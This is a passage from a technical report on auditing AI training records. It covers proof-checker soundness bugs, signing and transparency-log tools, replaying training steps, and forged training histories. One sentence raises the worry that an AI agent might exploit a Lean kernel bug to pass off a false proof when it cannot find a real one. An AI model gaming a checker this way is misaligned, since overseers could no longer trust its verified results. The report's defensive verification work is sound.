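"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports no protocol bugs in the three systems it examined, after a search of more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs do have such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered. The sample is small, and all three systems were prototypes.

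A specification bug in IronFleet shows how verification can miss an omission. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code discarded the duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count discarding duplicates as part of their correctness property. In a provenance log, the same omission would allow one deployment approval to appear twice.

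The experiment also suggests a way to test other specifications, and the researchers automated it. Their tool disables small parts of a program and tries the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require the disabled part. An expert working for the auditor could delete the verifier's final comparison with the root, and the proof should then fail.

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer crashed or hung a server, but some were harder to notice. If Verdi could not open its snapshot file during recovery because of a temporary error, it treated the file as missing and restarted without that part of its history. If a log server did this, witnesses would refuse its next checkpoint. Verdi also relied on one call to the operating system to return a whole request, when it may return only part. The auditor's verifier needs little connecting code, but it could have the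 same bug and reject a valid inclusion proof that arrived in two pieces.

### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Lean's kernel accepts or rejects proofs. A soundness bug in a kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, so a dishonest developer could use it to "prove" the inclusion theorem for a verifier that accepts every entry.

On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already worked. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a more troubling example, an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually produces 1.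 Kumar's disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the failure in a postmortem on 1 August. The forum user skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define data types with parameters. When one type was nested inside another in a certain way, the kernel dropped any parameter that the type's fields did not mention, so it never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter. Kumar's proof supplied an ill-formed expression there. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept this expression.

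Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before. De Moura described the kernel's bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. A user could trigger the bug only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal interface would have caught the bad expression.

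According to Lean's release note of 28 July, this attack was not stopped by Comparator, a tool for validating Lean proofs from untrusted sources. Running a second checker helps only if the two do not share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its author had adapted the kernel's code for these types.

Other proof checkers, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited a bug in a Lean function that cuts up text, so that check marks appeared beside a nonsensical proof. An auditor should therefore have the proof exported and run through separate checkers instead of relying on what Lean displays.

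### A checker with its own proof

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes the sudden run of discoveries to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. People also worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug when it could not find a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36. Breitner wanted a checker that was itself proved never to accept a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean, which had already exposed one soundness bug, but the proof was unfinished. On 30 July, Breitner began with a different idea, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library,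 but was too slow for practical use. Along the way he built a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types, including nested ones, from a few basic types. He calls this tool a crucial step towards con-leche, his formally verified checker.

Con-leche soon had a demanding test when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined earlier. The official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that nanoda took less than 28 minutes.

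The same checks would take little work for a log verifier, whose proof might be at most a twentieth as long. They are worth repeating on a computer that the developer does not control.

Using a verified checker still requires some trust. Another checker has to check the proof about con-leche, and a compiler has to turn con-leche into machine code. The logician Kurt Gödel also proved in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for such a logic never accepts a contradiction must therefore assume something that the logic can't prove. Few mathematicians worry about these assumptions, and the practical problem has been ordinary programming errors.

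### The dispute over "formally verified"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". When verification took experts years, readers could assume that nobody would risk their reputation on a trivial theorem, and other researchers reviewed the best-known projects and built on them. AI has since produced far more proofs than this small community can examine. Keles is optimistic about the method, but argues that the definitions, models and provers remain hard for a person to check, whereas anyone can check a bug report.

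Concerns about overlooked assumptions in proofs predate AI-written proofs. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) compares a proof's assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy, which people discover after a disaster. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

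Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive strong guarantees. He objects to the hope of proving that an AI system will behave safely in the world. Steve Omohundro, who advocates such proofs, replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but not the conclusions, partly because he expects much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also questions whether proofs can make AI safe, but supports using AI to develop verified software.

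Defenders of verification say that the trusted part is small, that people can review it, and that the work it requires is done only once. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who said in 2009 that seL4's proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that attackers and reviewers have to look at what remains. He called this a big deal but not an absolute guarantee.

Dickson's argument has little force for the log verifier, because the verifier's input is a string of bytes and a few formulas completely define the right answer. The argument applies fully to the claim that entry 2 names the dataset used in training, because that claim is about what happened on the developer's machines.

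Keles is right about the wording even in this simple case. "Verified log" could mean that the verifier never crashes, that the server never loses an entry, or that some component computes SHA-256 correctly. The claim would be more useful if the developer gave the hash of the verifier's file, named the property proved, such as the inclusion theorem, and listed the processor model, operating system and proof checker the claim depends on.

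The trusted part can be small here. The tree formulas and the inclusion theorem fit on about a page, though the definitions of SHA-256, the signature scheme and the processor add much more. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal depends on about 26,000 trusted lines. A log server would lose much of this advantage, because it needs the kind of network and disk code that contained most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found.

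Most auditors could not review even a short specification themselves. But every log that follows RFC 9162 uses the same formulas, so one careful public review could serve the auditors of all these logs.

Only part of the work is done once. The formulas stay the same, and many other proofs share the processor model and the checker, but a proof about a binary needs at least some new work whenever the binary changes. Soundness bugs also create work after a proof is finished. Auditors who had relied on Lean's kernel and nanoda before the repairs of July 2026 would have had to update both and check their proofs again.

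## Which open-source tools are candidates for verification

A developer can download most of the software it needs to keep the eight entries. Open-source projects provide record formats, signing programs and logs, and two prototypes cover a whole training pipeline. Many organisations run the same code, so a proof about one of these tools would be useful to many of them. None of the tools appears to have a formal proof of its own code yet, although some cryptographic libraries they could call have one.

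### Formats for signed statements

The auditor's software can check an entry only if it can locate the fingerprint, the signer and the kind of event. in-toto, a framework from software security, gives signed statements a common layout. Each statement has a subject identified by its hash, a type, and a body whose fields depend on the type. For entry 7, the subject would be the new weights, and the body could list the fingerprints from entries 1 to 4, so that one signature covers the claimed inputs and the output. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) explain in *Atlas* that in-toto also lets a pipeline's owner specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. A policy for the hiring model could require someone other than the engineer who trained it to sign entry 8.

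SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) combines graded security requirements for build systems with a format for recording how a build system produced a file. Software vendors are adopting it, and some developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning. The candidates for verification are the programs that read these records and compare them with a policy, since the format itself contains no code to verify.

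An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's parts, based on the component lists that companies publish for ordinary software. In *Unpacking AI's black box*, Grác and Ukrop write that no standard for it is widely adopted. The AI extension of SPDX, an established software format, covers the energy used in training but not the number of operations, which European law regulates. It therefore has no natural place for the computing figure in entry 6. MITRE is leading work on a more complete standard. Grác and Ukrop add that most users could not check whether a bill of materials matches the model they received.

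The Trusted AI Bill of Materials, or TAIBOM, adds signatures. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) defines separate records for datasets, training code, configuration and weights, which closely fit entries 2, 3, 4 and 7. Each record has a version and a signed hash, and links lead from the weights back to the data and code. Safronov and colleagues compare the design with SPDX, CycloneDX (another software format) and model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their own models. They conclude that only TAIBOM helps to detect poisoned training data. But a signed hash would not reveal examples that an intruder added before the hash was computed. The researchers also compared only lists of features and did not test the designs on real attacks.

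### Signing

Sigstore is a set of free tools and public services for signing files without long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and a certificate authority called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. A program called Cosign signs the file, records the signature in a log called Rekor, and bundles the signature and certificate with the evidence from the log. The auditor has to trust the login provider and Fulcio, because either could let an impostor sign entry 8 in the approver's name. The approver could notice this by watching the log for entries under her identity, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* recommends.

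Package repositories have adopted Sigstore quickly. The project lists adoption by PyPI, the main Python repository, in November 2024, by Maven Central for Java in January 2025, and by NVIDIA's model catalogue in July 2025. Six client programs in five languages can verify entries in the newest version of the log, so a proof about one would not cover the other five. A seventh, written in C, runs under DOS, and its developers say they put portability ahead of features and correctness.

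Most of Sigstore uses the P-256 curve and SHA-256, which the developers deliberately hard-coded to keep the system simple. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes work to make this choice more flexible. Rekor and Fulcio now accept a configurable list of algorithms, and Trail of Bits has written a Go implementation of ML-DSA.

The Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) model-signing project applies the same methods to AI models. Its Python library hashes a model of any format or size and signs the result using either Sigstore, a certificate, or an ordinary key pair. In February 2026, a contributor presented a compatible Go version that also supports keys stored in hardware, and then offered it to Sigstore.

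A model signature corresponds only to entry 7. According to Google (2025), the signature's guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised", which is the condition the auditor wants to examine. OpenSSF (2025) planned to add training data sources, hardware and other details to the signature format. The signature would then cover those details too, but the developer would still supply them.

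### Logs

Trillian, a log server that Google wrote in Go, has supported Certificate Transparency, the Go language's checksum database and Sigstore. It builds the Merkle tree over whatever bytes it receives. According to Google's *Trillian*, a separate program must decide which entries to admit and make sure equivalent versions of the same data get the same identifier. A proof about Trillian would therefore not cover the code that turns entry 2 into bytes. Google has put Trillian into maintenance mode and recommends that new operators try its successor, Tessera.

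Tessera is a Go library that stores the log as static files called tiles, which take few resources to copy and serve. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announced its general release. Valsorda built a public-key directory on these tools and added transparency in under 500 lines of code.

Rekor version 1 is in maintenance mode, while version 2, which uses Tessera, has been in production since October 2025. The developers intended to make version 2 the default, but Sigstore has announced that the public service will keep version 1 "for the foreseeable future". They want to avoid disrupting users twice, because version 2 and post-quantum signatures both require changes to client programs. Some projects have moved to version 2 on their own, including one described in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

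The choice matters to the auditor because version 2 includes witnessing, which Sigstore's developers enabled in version 2.0.1, according to the project's *Releases*. Version 2 also has less code to verify. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists nine entry types that were removed, leaving one for signed files and one for signed statements. But version 2 does not store the statements themselves. If the developer loses the text of entry 2, Rekor can confirm its fingerprint but cannot return the text.

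### Whole pipelines

AICert, from the company Mithril Security, is meant to connect the dataset in entry 2 to the weights in entry 7. According to Millet's *AICert v1.0*, the developer supplies a configuration file for fine-tuning, and AICert produces a model card that ties the resulting weights to hashes of the code and data. A Trusted Platform Module, a security component that can sign measurements of the software on a machine, signs the card. AICert uses virtual modules, so the auditor must also trust whoever provides them, usually a cloud company.

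Millet suggests that developers could use AICert's card to prove that a model was not trained on copyrighted or biased data. The card could help show this for the fine-tuning data if someone inspects the hashed files. It could not rule out such data in the base model, because AICert is a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning.

Atlas, from Intel Labs, covers more stages. A client program runs beside each step of the pipeline, hashes the step's inputs and outputs, and collects evidence from the processor about the software that ran. It then signs a statement that includes the hash of each input's statement. The statements form a chain that someone can follow from the deployed model back to the prepared data. Spoczynski and colleagues stored the statements in an extended version of Rekor. They also wrote a Rust library of about 2,300 lines to produce the statements in C2PA, a format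 designed for the history of photographs and videos.

They tested the prototype by fine-tuning two small models, BERT and the BGE reranker:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training time | Under 8% in every test |
| Time to verify a model | Grows in proportion to the model's size |
| Saving from caching and parallel checks | Up to 50% of verification time, compared with Atlas without them |
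| Repeated check of an unchanged component | Nearly constant time |

The overhead is low enough to be practical, but Spoczynski and colleagues call the tests preliminary and give no absolute times. They also identify a gap in hardware evidence from graphics processors, which perform most of the computation in training large models. It is therefore hard to estimate the overhead at a leading AI company from these figures.

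Atlas assumes that the log service and the verifiers are honest. It treats cloud providers, model repositories and model producers as possible attackers, yet its designers expect model vendors to run log services too. If the hiring developer ran one, the auditor would have to trust her main suspect. For convenience, the prototype also puts the verification code inside the client program on the provider's machines. An auditor would have to move that code to her own computer.

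The caching would need particular care in a proof, because a verifier that reused an old result for a changed file would silently accept the change. The first version to prove should probably omit the cache.

### Verified parts

HACL*, the cryptographic library from Project Everest, includes P-256 and SHA-2 (the family that contains SHA-256), so it could supply the cryptography for a verifier of today's Sigstore records. Bhargavan reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that 245,000 lines of verified F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The proofs cover memory safety and agreement with mathematical specifications.

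In nine years of use, the HACL* team twice found mistakes in the library's specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different kinds of computer. This matches experience with seL4 and the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

Bhargavan's company also develops libcrux, a newer Rust library that includes ML-DSA. In February 2026 he wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later described thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including two places where the ML-DSA signature checker departed from the standard. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. One was a wrong definition of multiplication for ML-DSA, which undermined proofs about a fast version of the code. *Verification Facade*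 (Kobeissi, 2026) also found gaps in hax, the tool that translates Rust into F* for these proofs. Log operators moving to ML-DSA should therefore not choose a library just because someone has called it verified.

AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, has proofs for selected algorithms, and its developers document the proofs' conditions unusually well. Amazon Web Services' *aws-lc-verification* lists SHA-384 and SHA-512 but not SHA-256, the hash that most of Sigstore uses. In 2024 it also listed signatures on the larger curve P-384, but the proof assumed that the multiplication used to check signatures was correct. That assumption would matter to the auditor because this multiplication is the main calculation in a signature check. In a later copy, Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, the rows for elliptic curves are hidden. The P-384 signature proof had about 1,500 lines and took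 703 seconds to run, according to Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024), so developers could easily repeat it after each change.

For ML-DSA, Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 193 proofs about C code and 27 about assembly. The assembly proofs establish that each routine computes the right result. The C proofs cover memory and type safety, and Kostic (2026) notes that Amazon's proofs of C code establish correct results only in some cases. These proofs do not show that the complete checker accepts all valid signatures and no others. Rust programs can call AWS-LC through the aws-lc-rs library.

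There is a precedent for verifying the Merkle tree code. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (2021) proves the correctness of the algorithm that Ethereum's deposit contract uses to update its root. The proof was completed in October 2020, a month before the contract was deployed, and holds for any hash function and tree height. It covers the algorithm but not the compiled contract. The contract's tree also has a fixed height, whereas a tree under RFC 9162 changes shape as it grows, so a log verifier would need a new but similar proof.

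Dafny can translate verified programs into Go, the language of Cosign, Rekor and Tessera, but the translator becomes part of the trusted computing base. With Verus, engineers instead write the specification and proof hints inside an ordinary Rust program, and the compiler ignores them when it builds the binary. Verus would suit Atlas's library or sigstore-rust, a client donated to Sigstore. Sigstore-rust passes Sigstore's conformance tests, and OpenSSF has funded a thorough review of it.

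### The tools compared

| Tool | Goes in | Comes out | Language and size | Status in late 2026 | Must be trusted | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Hashes, details of a step, a key | Signed statement, result of a policy check | Format with libraries in several languages | In wide use | Signers, author of the policy | None known |
| SLSA | Build inputs and settings | Record of the build | Format and guidelines | In use for software, early use for models | Build system | None known |
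| TAIBOM | Data, code, configuration, weights | Linked, signed records | Format and small toolkit | Research project | Signers | None known |
| Sigstore's Cosign | File and login, or a key | Bundle, or a verdict on one | Go, large program | Active | Login provider, Fulcio | None known |
| OpenSSF model signing | Model files, login or key | Signature over the model | Python, small library | Version 1.1.1, Go version offered | Signer, training machines | None known |
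| Rekor | Hash, signature, public key | Inclusion proof, checkpoint | Go, server | Version 1 in maintenance but the default, version 2 in production | Witnesses and monitors for honesty, operator for service | None known for the code |
| Trillian | Bytes from another program | Inclusion and consistency proofs | Go, several servers and a database | Maintenance mode | As for Rekor | None known for the code |
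| Tessera | Bytes from another program | Tiles, checkpoint | Go, library | Version 1.0 released | As for Rekor | None known for the code |
| Atlas | Files and processor evidence from each step | Chain of signed statements | Rust, 2,300-line library plus services | Research prototype | Log service, verifiers, processor | None known |
| AICert | Fine-tuning configuration, code, data | Signed model card | Small open-source tool | Proof of concept | Security module and its provider | None known |
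| HACL* | Data and keys | Hashes, signatures, verdicts | F*, 245,000 lines | In Firefox and Linux | F*, compilers, connecting code | Memory safety and correct results |
| AWS-LC | Data and keys | Hashes, signatures, verdicts | C and assembly, large library | Active | Proof tools, compiler, unproved functions | Selected algorithms |

### An order of work

An expert with AI agents and a few months could not verify everything in this table. The best order depends on which bugs would go unnoticed without a proof. For an auditor who suspects the developer, it would be:

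| Order | Part | Bug in the eight-entry example | Property that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor's verifier | It accepts a false entry 8 that comes with the log's genuine evidence for entry 3 | If it accepts a record, the log entry contains that record's hash, signature and key |
| 2 | Parser | It accepts a test report signed by the approver as entry 8 | Every input yields either a record of the requested type or a rejection |
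| 3 | Code that turns a record into bytes | Entry 5 has the same bytes for run 1 on 12 machines as for run 11 on 2 machines | Different records always give different bytes |
| 4 | Signing client | The weights fill 30 files, and entry 7 covers only 29 | The signed list contains every file with its correct hash |
| 5 | Log server | After a crash, it writes entry 3 over entry 2 | An entry with a receipt stays at its position |

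The verifier is the first candidate for formal verification because nobody complains when it wrongly accepts a record, whereas the developer will quickly object if it rejects a genuine one. It is also small, at perhaps 3,000 lines by the earlier estimate, and runs on the auditor's own machine.

The first bug in the table was in Cosign. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that Cosign should check the log's signature on an entry and then compare the entry with the file's hash, its signature and the signer's key. Under some settings Cosign did not compare them properly, so a bundle could pass with an unrelated log entry. Someone who had stolen the approver's key could sign a false approval and attach any genuine entry, and the approver would not find the misuse by watching the log.

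Cosign's developers fixed the bug in January 2026, in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. Version 2 was vulnerable by default, though version 3 was not. MITRE's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026) rates the severity as medium, at 5.5 out of 10. The attacker needs the signer's key first, but one of the main reasons to have a log is to expose the misuse of stolen keys.

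The developers had already fixed this fault once. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a group of Cosign flaws from 2022, one of which let verification succeed immediately on an invalid log entry. A later reorganisation of the code undid the fix, and the developers have now added a test for it. If the specification had required the comparisons, a proof rechecked after every change would have failed as soon as they stopped working.

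The inclusion theorem alone does not require them. The unrelated entry was in the log, so even a fully verified inclusion check would have accepted it. The specification has to connect the auditor's record to the log entry.

Parsers are the next candidates because the verifier can only check what they output. OSV's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026) describes a second fault, from April. One of Cosign's commands could print "Verified OK" for a correctly signed statement that it could not parse, or whose type differed from the one the user had asked for. With the newer bundle format, Cosign did not check the type at all. The signature was valid in each case, so a proof about the cryptography would not have revealed the bug.

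A parser can also read a well-formed statement differently from the program that wrote it. If a statement contains the field "dataset" twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last. The auditor and the developer could then read different fingerprints from the same signed bytes. The specification should require the parser to reject any statement that repeats a field.

The third part, which turns a record into bytes, is short but easy to get wrong. If a program joins the run number and the number of machines without a separator, run 1 on 12 machines and run 11 on 2 machines both become "112", so the two records have the same hash even if the hash function has no known collisions. Writing the length before each field prevents this, because the first record becomes "1:1" followed by "2:12" and the second becomes "2:11" followed by "1:2". The signing envelope that in-toto and Sigstore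 use does the same. The proof that different records produce different bytes is short because each length shows where its field ends.

This code needs a proof before the signing client does because the auditor can't detect this code's mistakes by comparing hashes, whereas she can often catch the client's. For example, if entry 7 omits one of the 30 weight files, a strict verifier will reject the unlisted file, which is another reason to specify the verifier first. A proof about the client would be of little use against a dishonest developer, who could run a different program, but it would prevent an honest developer from leaving such a gap in its own records.

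The log server is the last candidate for verification because witnesses and monitors can catch it if it changes an entry. It is also the part that projects replace most readily. A proof about Trillian would now describe a server in maintenance mode, and one about Rekor version 1 would need replacing when the public service stops using that version. The tree formulas have stayed the same through these changes, so the theorem about the verifier's inclusion check would still hold. A change of signature scheme would affect only a separate part of the verifier.

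### The case against this order

An honest developer is more likely to lose records than to forge them, and a verified checker can't restore a lost entry. Some server bugs also damage a log permanently. TesseraCT, a certificate log built on Tessera, mishandled certain chains of certificates, and Transparency.dev's *Releases* told operators to retire any log that had stored one. Sigstore's public service aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. A developer whose client dropped entries during those hours would have gaps in their records without having been dishonest.

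The argument for leaving the server until last also assumes that somebody checks it. Even in Certificate Transparency, checking is patchy. Chrome checks random samples, but Treitz notes that other browsers neither do this nor check inclusion proofs. Depending on the software, a log may also be able to distinguish a user who requests one inclusion proof from a monitor that downloads everything, and so show them different versions. An AI developer's log might have a single reader who arrives a year later, so without witnesses it could go unchecked until then.

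These objections change what some developers should do first. A developer that trusts its own staff and mainly fears losing data should start with copies on separate machines, which cost much less than a proof. Its first proof should then cover the short path from when an entry arrives to when the server issues a receipt, because if the server drops an entry before copying it, the entry will be missing from every copy. Tessera is a better candidate for this proof than the older servers because its developers are still working on it.

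For the auditor, the verifier is still the first candidate for verification. She can ask for witnesses and backup copies in a contract and check whether they exist, but if her verifier accepts a false entry 8, she has no reason to look further.

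## Whether the record matches what happened

The log can contain a false entry even if the auditor's verifier, the parser and the log server all have complete proofs and honest witnesses countersign every checkpoint. Suppose the developer's script hashes a balanced file of job applications for entry 2, but the training program opens a different file, in which older applicants rarely got the job. The log will preserve the false entry unchanged, and the proofs may make the auditor more likely to believe it.

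The error happens at the capture point, before any verified software receives the entry. Records can fail there in three ways:

| Failure | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | Entry 2 gives the hash of a file that the training program never opened | Repeating part of the training with the named file |
| Missing entry | The developer ran the fine-tuning three times and recorded one run | Accounting for the machines' time, power or traffic |
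| True hash of data nobody can inspect | Entry 2 is correct, but the developer has deleted the file or won't show it | Inspection inside a sealed computer, if the file still exists |

When the file is unavailable, the log is still accurate, but the auditor can't tell from the hash whether the file is balanced. If the developer's only worry is confidentiality, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a workaround. The auditor holds only hashes, and the developer loads the files into a computing cluster with no permanent storage or outside communication, which then runs the auditor's tests. If the developer has deleted the file, no test is possible, so the two sides should agree in advance that a missing file counts as a failed check.

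### Repeating the training

The auditor can test for a false entry 2 because different training data produces different weights. Training consists of many small steps. In step *t*, the program takes the current weights *W*<sub>t</sub> and a batch of examples, and computes slightly better weights:

*W*<sub>t+1</sub> = STEP(*W*<sub>t</sub>, batch<sub>t</sub>, settings)

If the developer saved and logged both sets of weights, the auditor can repeat the step with examples from the file in entry 2 and compare her result with the saved *W*<sub>t+1</sub>. A series of such steps leads from the base model in entry 1 to the weights in entry 7. By repeating them, she can check whether training on the file in entry 2 produced the weights in entry 7, which she can't do with fingerprints alone.

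*ReplayAudit* (2026) tests this approach on a case close to the hiring model, in which a customer pays another company to fine-tune a language model. The experiments repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step reproduced the recorded weights bit for bit.

Repeating a computation can check only the entries that describe one. It can't test when the run started, or whether the approver in entry 8 read anything before approving. Repeating a training run also links the dataset only to the recorded weights, which may not be the deployed ones. A developer could train an unobjectionable model, record it truthfully and deploy another. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare hashes of the deployed and recorded weights, or check whether the recorded weights reproduce some of the deployed model's answers.

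### Computers that disagree about arithmetic

Bit-for-bit agreement is hard to get. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep only a few significant digits, so they round after each addition and the result can depend on the order. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

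65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format has no exact value for −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add many products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design. Badash and colleagues report that one small calculation, whose exact answer is 0.002, gives 0.0020 on NVIDIA's A100 and 0 on its L40S. Such differences can grow over a training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions. Two training runs could therefore produce models that rank the same applicant differently, even if both were carried out honestly.

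The auditor could accept small differences, but a dishonest developer could then hide changes within the tolerance. The developer can instead make its chips add numbers in a fixed order, which made each step about 9–13% slower in *ReplayAudit*. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* reports a slowdown of 1.6% for a model with 7 billion weights and texts of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens. Fixing the order is harder for the largest models because developers split each layer across several GPUs in one machine. The fixed-order settings available for that arrangement reduced communication bandwidth by 64–89%, although a purpose-built program might avoid the loss.

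*OPEN-1B* (2026) lets anyone repeat any step of a large training run on a single piece of ordinary hardware, even if it differs from the original. It provides the data, every saved set of weights and the software for checking them. No single auditor could afford to repeat the whole run, but many auditors can each certify a few steps. A company with confidential applications in its dataset could not publish this much.

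Badash and colleagues leave the developer's training as it is and put the extra work on the auditor. They used chosen inputs to work out how three NVIDIA chip designs round and order their additions, then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor needs to know which GPU the developer used, and must also reproduce the other operations in training, although matrix multiplication makes up most of the work.

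### How many steps to check

Repeating every step would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor checks a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the recorded steps is false and she repeats *k* steps chosen at random. One check misses the false steps with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Her chance of catching at least one is therefore:

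1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.049, so she has a 95% chance.

| Steps checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so the same 300 checks take about 3% as much computation as the training in a run of 10,000 steps, and 0.03% in a run of a million. They take more if the developer saved the weights only every fifty steps, for example, because the auditor then has to repeat fifty steps to check one. But the checks can easily miss rare falsehoods. If the developer added undeclared examples to one step out of 10,000, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

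The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will choose, or change the record after finding out. A transparency log helps if the developer logs the hashes of all the saved weights and witnesses countersign a checkpoint covering them before the auditor draws her random numbers.

A failed check does not always mean fraud, because chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a very large run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 errors. If they affected 0.1% of the steps, an auditor who checked 300 steps would have a 26% chance of finding at least one affected step. Telling these errors apart from deliberate changes is still an open problem. A small fine-tuning run of 40 GPU-hours would probably contain no such errors,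 so a mismatch there would be more suspicious.

### Forged training histories

The sampling formula assumes that a false step fails when the auditor repeats it, but a forger would look for a false history in which every step passes.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced saved weights as evidence of training, mainly to settle who owns a model. Someone who trained the model has the intermediate weights, while a thief usually has only the final ones. The verifier repeats some of the training steps and accepts small differences from the saved weights. A forgery counts as successful if it passes these checks and takes less computation than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that forgers can defeat the scheme and that a provable repair would require solving open problems in learning theory.

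Forgery matters for data records as well as for ownership. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that two different training histories could end in the same weights. The evidence would then support both the claim that the developer trained the model on certain examples and its denial. In the hiring case, the disputed examples might be the applications from older people.

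*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. Someone who steals a model has no reason to forge its training history if that costs more than training a model. But a developer might pay more than that to hide a dataset, so the method has to withstand forgers with large budgets.

Their first defence takes away the developer's control over the order of the examples. The developer hashes each example *d*<sub>i</sub> and computes a seed:

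*s* = HASH(HASH(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ HASH(*d*<sub>n</sub>) ‖ *r*)

The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer chooses the short random number *r*, so they can run several experiments on one dataset. Changing a single letter in one application produces an unrelated order, so a forger can't arrange examples to steer the training towards weights chosen in advance. In a fine-tuning run, entry 1 already fixes the starting weights, so the seed would only have to fix the order.

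The second defence relies on the way models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For an example *d* and weights *W*, Choi and colleagues compute:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on *d*

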